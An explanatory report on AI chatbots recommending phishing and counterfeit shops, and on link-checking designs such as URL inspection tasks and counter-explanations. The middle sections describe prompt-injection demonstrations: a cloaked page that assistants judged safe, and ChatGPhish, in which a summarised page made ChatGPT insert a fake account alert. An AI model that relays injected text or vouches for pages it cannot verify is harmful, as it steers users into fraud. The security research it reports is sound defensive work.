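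The risk also depended on the question. When asked about regional shops and international delivery, the chatbots gave risky sites 16% of the time, and they sometimes made up regional sites for brands that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. The chatbots gave risky links for well-known brands about half as often as for small ones.

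Podqi ran the test in two rounds, and the share of risky answers fell from 12% in the first to 7% in the second. If the chatbots really improved that much within a month, any single figure will soon be out of date. The figures also don't show whether chatbots are more dangerous than ordinary search engines, which scammers can also manipulate, as Landymore points out.

### Asking where to log in

In 2025, Netcraft, which sells brands protection against phishing, asked a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to SC Media) for the login pages of 50 brands. According to Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, 34% of the 131 addresses the model gave didn't belong to the brand. Nearly 30% were inactive or unregistered, and another 5% belonged to unrelated businesses.

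Netcraft found that more than one in three of the web addresses the model gave were not owned by the brand. It concluded that the same share of users could end up at the wrong site, but it didn't count users, and most of the wrong addresses led nowhere at the time. The danger was that a scammer could register one of them and wait for the model to send people there.

Perplexity, which searches the web, made a more serious mistake. According to Information Security Buzz, Netcraft asked it for the login address of the bank Wells Fargo, saying a bookmark had stopped working. Perplexity listed a convincing copy of the bank's site, hosted on Google's website-building service, above the real one.

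Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* describes a June 2026 test that is the closest thing to a repeat with newer assistants. Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retailers, and received 2,905 answers with 20,706 links. It found malicious links in about 49 of the answers (1.7%). Perplexity again did worst. In one answer, Copilot's first link was a fake Wells Fargo login page. Another assistant, asked for the official website of the department store Kohl's, recommended a fake shop.

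The 34% figure includes every address the brand didn't own, while the 1.7% figure includes only live sites that attackers controlled, so the difference doesn't show that the problem shrank. The 2025 model had no web search and made up plausible addresses. Assistants that search the web probably give fewer wrong addresses because they can look them up, but they can also find a scammer's page and pass it on. Such a mistake is more dangerous than an invented address because a scammer already runs the site.

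### How a fake shop gets recommended

Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found that ChatGPT recommended fraudulent copies of the British shoe and bag chain Russell & Bromley when asked for "popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags", Futurism reports. The chain went into administration in January 2026. The retailer Next absorbed it and its official website disappeared, but people kept looking for its products. According to TechSpot, such fraudulent sites take orders, deliver nothing and steal payment details. Ask Silver also found ChatGPT linking to copies of the home furnishings shop Dunelm.

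With the real site gone, users have nothing to compare the fake with. This could also defeat a scam checker such as SmishX, which treats the top Google result for a brand as its real address. If a copy ranked first, SmishX would be comparing the fake with itself.

Ask Silver suggested that someone might have deliberately "poisoned" the model behind ChatGPT. That is possible, but ChatGPT may simply have searched for a shop that no longer existed and found only the copies.

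Deliberate manipulation does work in tests, however. *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams* (Caswell, 2026) describes Cornell University research showing that a small amount of planted text can steer an AI's answer. Netcraft cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional attempts to manipulate search results. Text written specifically for AI search doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers, although the doubled rate may still be small.

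Newer models may be harder to fool. The marketing agency Fractl invented a company and placed it beside five real competitors in simulated search results. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that six of the nine models tested recommended the invented company in at least 94% of runs, and two others did so less often or with reservations. Only the newest, Claude Fable 5, consistently left it out and explained that it couldn't verify the company existed. Because Fractl supplied the search results, the test didn't measure whether a scammer could get a fake company into real ones.

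### One page, two readings

A cautious user might ask an assistant whether a strange web page is safe. Many assistants read the page's underlying text, while the user sees what her browser displays. The two usually match, but whoever builds the page can make them differ.

In December 2025 LayerX, a company that sells security products, tested eleven assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, on a page it had built this way. The text available to the assistants was mostly harmless fan fiction about a video game. A person who opened the page saw instructions that would have given an attacker control of her computer. All eleven called the page safe, and many of their answers encouraged the user to follow the instructions.

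LayerX tested the trick only on assistants that read a page's text without displaying the page, so its results don't support its claim that the trick can compromise "every AI system in the market". A tool that also examines a screenshot, as SmishX does, might notice the instructions.

LayerX says Microsoft was the only company to fix the problem fully. Google first gave the report a high priority, then closed it in January 2026, saying the attack was "overly reliant on social engineering". OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the maker of the Dia browser replied that their programmes for reporting security flaws did not cover the attack. Perplexity called it a known limitation of language models and compared it to a user following bad advice from any website.

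These replies make some sense. Nobody breaks into the assistant, and the user has to carry out the instructions herself. A company can also fix a problem that its reporting programme doesn't cover. But Perplexity's comparison leaves out that the user asked because she suspected the website's advice might be bad, and the assistant told her it was fine.

### The attacker's words in the assistant's answer

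A web page can also influence what an assistant writes. For *ChatGPhish*, published in May 2026, researchers at Permiso, another security company, asked ChatGPT to summarise web pages they had prepared. ChatGPT wrote a normal summary, then added a false alert about a new device on the user's account, with a link the researchers had chosen. Nothing in the answer showed that the alert had come from the page.

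Permiso calls this a transfer of trust. Most people would be wary of an account warning in the middle of a stranger's website, but the same warning looks official in a ChatGPT answer. The usual advice about unexpected emails doesn't help much, since the user opened ChatGPT herself and asked for the summary. Permiso had earlier found a similar problem with Microsoft's Copilot, where the attacker's text was in an email the user wanted summarised.

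OpenAI couldn't reproduce the problem from Permiso's first report in April. It classed a more detailed report as not applicable, then as a duplicate of an issue somebody had already raised. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* says OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem when the research came out. Both this demonstration and LayerX's are at least six months old, and the products may have changed since.

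Planted text can also affect later conversations. Some assistants save facts about the user, and Microsoft warns that an outsider who gets a false "fact" into this memory can keep influencing the assistant's answers. For example, if the memory wrongly listed a fraudulent shop as one the user trusts, the assistant might recommend it weeks later, when she could no longer connect the advice with the page that caused it.

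### Why this is worse than an ordinary mistake

An assistant's average accuracy is a poor guide to how it handles questions that scammers target. Ordinary mistakes are spread over many subjects, so a user who asks a few questions will probably avoid them. But a scammer looks for a question that the assistant reliably gets wrong, then prepares a site for everyone who asks it. In Podqi's test, 8% of ChatGPT answers contained a risky site, but someone looking for Russell & Bromley bags may have faced a much higher risk.

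Asking the same chatbot whether the shop it recommended is genuine may not help either, because it may rely on the same misleading pages. A different chatbot can have the same weakness, as the eleven assistants in the LayerX test did. Users would do better to look for evidence that the scammer doesn't control, such as the web address printed on their bank card.

Users may also be less careful after an assistant has given an answer. When SmishX wrongly labeled a phishing message as safe, most of the people who had suspected it changed their minds. A shopper who asks for a good place to buy a coat may not suspect anything, and the answer gives her no reason to.

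We don't yet know how much people lower their guard for a link from a chatbot. According to Information Security Buzz, Netcraft argued in 2025 that people look less closely at web addresses when they use AI, but Netcraft's tests involved no users. An experiment could show two groups the same fake shop, one through a chatbot's recommendation and the other through search results, and compare how many people in each group try to pay. The answer would matter to many people. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports a survey of 4,189 UK adults by the consumer organisation Which?, in which more than half already used AI to search the web in September 2025.

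### Has anyone lost money?

LayerX and Permiso built their pages as demonstrations, and neither company reports that criminals have used the same methods on real users. Podqi asked prepared questions and didn't measure how many shoppers followed the links. The findings by Ask Silver and Netcraft are stronger evidence of a real danger because the assistants recommended scam sites run by actual criminals in answer to ordinary questions, though the links were found by testers rather than victims.

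There is little evidence from buyers. Crowdfund Insider's *Report Analyzes American E-Commerce Counterfeit Trends* (2025) describes a survey in which 28% of Americans who had bought counterfeits online said they had used AI tools in their search. But some of them wanted counterfeits, and using AI during a search doesn't mean the AI suggested the seller. A Tom's Guide journalist who fell for a fake shop now treats it as a warning sign if a shop turns up only in a chatbot's answers.

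The closest thing to a count of victims covers only programmers. In 2025 Netcraft found a fake programming tool for the cryptocurrency Solana that sent users' payments to an attacker. The attacker had promoted it with tutorials, forum posts and dozens of code projects. Information Security Buzz reports that at least five people had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some of which they appeared to have written with AI coding tools.

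## Which designs get people to check instead of defer?

The designs with the best evidence make people look at where a link leads before they can follow it. In one large experiment on phishing, such a design halved visits to fake sites but added several seconds per link. But these designs don't involve AI explanations. Researchers have tested ways to reduce overreliance on AI mainly on other tasks, such as answering science questions, where much of the overreliance remained.

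Many of these designs use cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick decision so that people have to think before they go on.

### Tested on phishing: a small task before the link opens

In *URL Inspection Tasks*, Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2025) gave people a short task whenever they clicked a link in an email. They had to pick out the site's domain from a list, highlight it in the address, or retype it. For example, a link to paypal.com-login.com leads to the domain com-login.com, but someone who expects PayPal will probably answer "paypal.com". The tool then shows them that their answer doesn't match the link and asks whether they still want to continue. The mismatch reveals the trick, so the software doesn't need to work out whether the email is phishing.

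In the main experiment, 1,573 people in the United States played an office worker with 14 emails, three of which were phishing. Some saw only a page that showed the link's address and asked them to confirm. Others had to drag the pieces of the address into place, a puzzle with no wrong answer. The last column gives sensitivity, calculated from each group's overall rates by treating every link people didn't follow as one they had flagged.

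| After clicking a link | Participants | Went on to a phishing site | Went on to a genuine site | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 248 | 74.5% | 90.6% | 0.66 |
| Page asking them to confirm | 240 | 57.2% | 87.9% | 0.99 |
| Puzzle with no wrong answer | 269 | 61.0% | 89.4% | 0.97 |
| Inspection task | 816 | 35.0% | 82.1% | 1.30 |

The inspection tasks nearly doubled d', so they helped people tell fake sites from real ones and didn't just make them more cautious. The puzzle did no better than the confirmation page, which suggests that people need to compare the address with the site they expected, not just handle it.

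The tasks did turn more people away from genuine sites. Lain and colleagues say this increase was not statistically significant, but a gap of 8.5 percentage points between groups this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Retyping the domain worked best against misspelt addresses such as "googie". People reached the fake site through only 17% of those links, compared with 79% without a task. But retyping took a median of 10 seconds, compared with three for the confirmation page, and people found it more annoying than the other tasks. In a follow-up with 500 people and almost twice as many emails, annoyance rose only slightly, though this was still a single paid session. The researchers recommend using the tasks only occasionally, in places that need high security.

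The tasks helped less in Japan, where 57% of the phishing links succeeded with the tasks and 61% with the confirmation page. The Japanese participants were older, and the addresses weren't in their native script. The tasks also can't protect someone who doesn't know a company's real domain, or who opens a malicious document on a genuine service such as Google Drive.

### Warnings at the link, with a tutorial

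In 2019, Petelka and colleagues tested phishing warnings on 701 people and found that a warning beside the link prevented more clicks than a banner above the email. The warning beside the link worked best when the original link was disabled, so that people could continue only by clicking the real address shown in the warning.

In *Restricting the Link*, Petelka, Berens and colleagues (2025) compared this restriction with a delay of two to five seconds before the link would open. Among 1,320 people, the restriction prevented more clicks than the delay, and combining them prevented the most. But the combination also stopped more people from opening a harmless link that carried a mistaken warning, so some of the effect was probably general caution. People found the delay more restrictive, particularly when they thought the warning was wrong. In total, 59% of participants said they had clicked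 on links because they felt safe in a research study, so the click rates are a poor guide to everyday behaviour.

*Better Together* (Berens, Schaub and colleagues, 2024) tested a browser add-on called TORPEDO. When the user hovers over a link, TORPEDO shows a box containing the address, with the domain highlighted. The box has a green frame if the site is popular, a blue one if the user has visited it at least twice before, and a grey one if the site is unfamiliar. A grey box includes a prompt to check the address, and TORPEDO disables the link for three seconds. The grey box also shows a warning triangle if the link has a suspicious feature, such as text that names a different site. A short tutorial explains the colours.

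The 409 participants judged 16 emails, half of them phishing. Some also watched a five-minute video about reading web addresses. These are five of the eight groups:

| Help | Participants | Phishing recognised | Genuine emails wrongly flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address in a plain box | 53 | 57% | 16% | 1.13 |
| TORPEDO without the tutorial | 58 | 63% | 14% | 1.42 |
| Video, address in a plain box | 47 | 91% | 18% | 2.12 |
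| TORPEDO with the tutorial | 63 | 86% | 2% | 2.51 |
| TORPEDO with the tutorial and video | 39 | 97% | 3% | 2.92 |

The paper also gives 2.66 for TORPEDO with the tutorial, but both figures are far above the result without the tutorial. On its own, TORPEDO was not significantly better than the plain box, even though its warnings already explained what to do.

The grey boxes without a triangle provide the best evidence that people were checking for themselves. They appeared on both phishing and genuine emails, so the box didn't show which emails were phishing. People who had seen the tutorial still recognised 80% of these phishing emails and accepted more than 99% of the genuine ones, compared with 59% and 89% for people who hadn't seen it. People who had seen the tutorial also accepted 97% of genuine emails with a warning triangle, whereas most people in the experiment by Cau and colleagues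 obeyed a false alarm. However, the Karlsruhe participants knew that their task was to spot phishing, which gave them a reason to examine every link.

The combined result may be too high. The researchers removed ten people as outliers, six from the combined group and four from the group with TORPEDO and the tutorial. These were probably low scorers, because the remaining people scored close to the maximum. People also had to answer questions about the video correctly before they could continue, so the results leave out anyone who hadn't paid attention to it.

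Still, the video seems worth five minutes. People who had seen only the tutorial recognised 54% of lookalike addresses, such as "arnazon" for "amazon", while those who had also seen the video recognised 92%. In his doctoral thesis, *When Awareness Fades and There Is No Support, the Phisher Has an Easy Game*, Berens (2024) found that the video's benefit lasted at least eight weeks, though he could analyse only 22 people. The benefit of a three-to-four-hour workshop wore off between the fourth and sixth months. A leaflet, a video or an interactive example restored it, but a poster didn't.

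### Tested on other tasks: answering before the AI does

A chatbot could ask for the user's own opinion before giving its verdict. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other forms of cognitive forcing on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to choose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested substitutes, but its suggestions were wrong for a quarter of the meals.

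Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The three forcing designs had similar results, so the table combines them. It shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove:

| Help | Right overall | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
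| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance, but they still did much worse than people without AI on the meals the AI got wrong. It also didn't improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that people did about five percentage points worse when the AI was right, which nearly cancelled out the gain when it was wrong.

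The SmishX experiments suggest that having people answer first isn't enough to stop them from deferring to the AI about phishing either. Participants judged every message before they saw SmishX's explanation, but this didn't give them any way to test the AI's verdict. Most of those who had suspected the cryptocurrency message still accepted SmishX's wrong verdict on it.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports mixed results elsewhere. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In five other studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. This may explain why the link designs work. Comparing two web addresses takes seconds, but a user has no quick way to check a claim such as "Amazon never asks for this".

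### Giving reasons why the AI may be wrong

A counter-explanation gives reasons to doubt the AI's answer. For example, an AI medical assistant might suggest bronchitis and then mention a symptom that fits another illness better. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether such explanations work better if shown only when people trust the AI too much.

In experiments on trust in AI, ordinary people answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Trust had a large effect on what they did next. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was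 low, compared with 40% otherwise.

Showing counter-explanations only when trust was above 8 reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10% to 23%. Always showing them helped less. When the AI was overconfident, people who always saw counter-explanations did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw any. The researchers suspect that people stop reading counter-explanations closely if they see them every time.

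A ten-second pause before the final decision also helped when trust was high, but a message that the AI was "thinking" didn't help when trust was low.

The final experiment used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each group. One group saw counter-explanations when their trust was above 8 and reasons supporting the AI's answer when it was below 5:

| | No change | Adjusted for trust |
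|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Under-reliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Correct final answers when trust was high or low | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This design would be hard to use in a scam checker. Participants reported their trust after every question, and none of the five methods the researchers tried could reliably detect very high or very low trust from people's behaviour. Participants also found out each time whether the AI had been right, which scam-checker users rarely do.

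It could also be dangerous to give a distrustful user more reasons to believe the AI. If the AI wrongly clears a phishing message, her doubts are correct, and the added reasons might persuade her to click. A safer version for phishing might give counter-explanations for some "safe" verdicts and never try to reassure a suspicious user, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Stating confidence, and saving effort for doubtful cases

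The evidence that a confidence figure helps people know when to check is weak. In the meal experiment, people who saw a message such as "The AI is 60% confident" when the AI was unsure did no better than people who saw only the explanation. In the main experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason, everyone saw a confidence figure, and people still relied too much on the AI when they trusted it.

A confidence figure also has to reflect how likely the AI's verdict is to be right. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes colouring the lower-probability words in a model's answer, with the strongest red for those below about 37%. But a model can give "legitimate" a very high probability as the next word and still be wrong about the email. A scammer who has tested versions of a message on the AI may even have chosen the one it rated legitimate with the highest confidence.

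General warnings that an AI can make mistakes do little, according to the review by Blanchard and colleagues. In one experiment, such a warning did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail look more promising, and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. A scam checker, for example, might display a note that it often can't determine where a link leads.

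*Checking, nudging or scoring?* (Zheng and Becker, 2023) tested an email banner that showed a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The 27 university staff who tried it rated it among the most useful of three tools, but they mainly noticed its orange colour and didn't read all the text. The study didn't measure whether the score made their judgements more accurate.

Software could instead block obvious phishing, let familiar links through, and ask the user to check only the rest. TORPEDO works roughly this way, leaving obvious phishing to the email filter. Suppose someone opens 40 links a day and each check takes ten seconds. Checking them all would take almost seven minutes, but if only two lead to unfamiliar sites, checking those would take 20 seconds.

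Software could wrongly treat a dangerous link as familiar. The fake Wells Fargo page that Perplexity recommended was on Google's website-building service, so a tool that trusts popular domains might have given it a green frame. Berens and colleagues didn't test green frames on phishing links, so their results don't show how often people would notice such a mistake.

### Rewriting a confident reply

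The following example is an illustration, not a tested design. Suppose a woman gets an email that seems to come from her energy company. It offers her a refund of £84 and asks her to log in through a button. She pastes the text into a chatbot, which replies:

> Good news, this email is legitimate. It's professionally written, doesn't pressure you, and describes a normal refund process. You can safely click the button.

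The chatbot hasn't seen the sender's address or the link, and a scammer could imitate everything it mentions. A better reply might be:

> Don't use the button in this email. I can't tell whether the email is genuine. The text you pasted looks like an ordinary refund notice, but a scammer could copy one. I couldn't see the sender's address or where the button leads, and I don't know whether you are owed a refund. To find out, open your energy company's app, or type in the web address from an old paper bill, and look for the refund in your account.

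In the new reply, the chatbot states what it checked, why that evidence is weak, and what it couldn't check. It also directs her to the company through a channel that didn't come from the email, so she can still claim a refund if she is owed one.

The chatbot is unsure about the email but gives definite advice. People in the study by Tariq and colleagues were more likely to follow definite answers, so a vague reply might not stop the user from clicking.

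The rewrite takes about 15 seconds longer to read, and people could start ignoring it if every answer sounded like this. If a chatbot has followed the link and reached the energy company's real domain, it should say so. To test the rewrite, researchers would have to show people both kinds of reply for phishing and genuine emails, then record whether they opened the app or ignored the email.

### Do people just want a quick answer?

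Someone who asks a chatbot about a strange email may only want a yes or no. If the chatbot keeps giving her things to check herself, she might switch to one that simply answers, or stop asking.

Some evidence supports this objection. In the meal experiment, people found the forcing designs more complex than seeing the answer at once, and those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also warns that too much disruption can reduce people's performance and trust. In Zheng and Becker's study, people often closed a pop-up immediately, and most didn't notice a button for checking emails until a researcher pointed it out.

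Forcing designs may also do less for people who don't enjoy mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, these designs raised the share of people who got the whole task right from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy mental effort. Among everyone else, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

People may dislike a task and still keep using the tool. Most people in the study by Lain and colleagues found the inspection tasks useful and not difficult. In the website experiment summarised in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, people whose trust matched the detector's real accuracy were more willing to keep using it, so disclosing a tool's limits may not drive users away. None of these studies followed people who could switch the tool off, so they can't show how many would.

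The objection applies most to designs that demand effort for every message, and less to a chatbot that gives a short instruction instead of a verdict. "Open your bank's app and look there" is almost as quick to read as "This is legitimate", and it still protects the user if the chatbot has misjudged the message.
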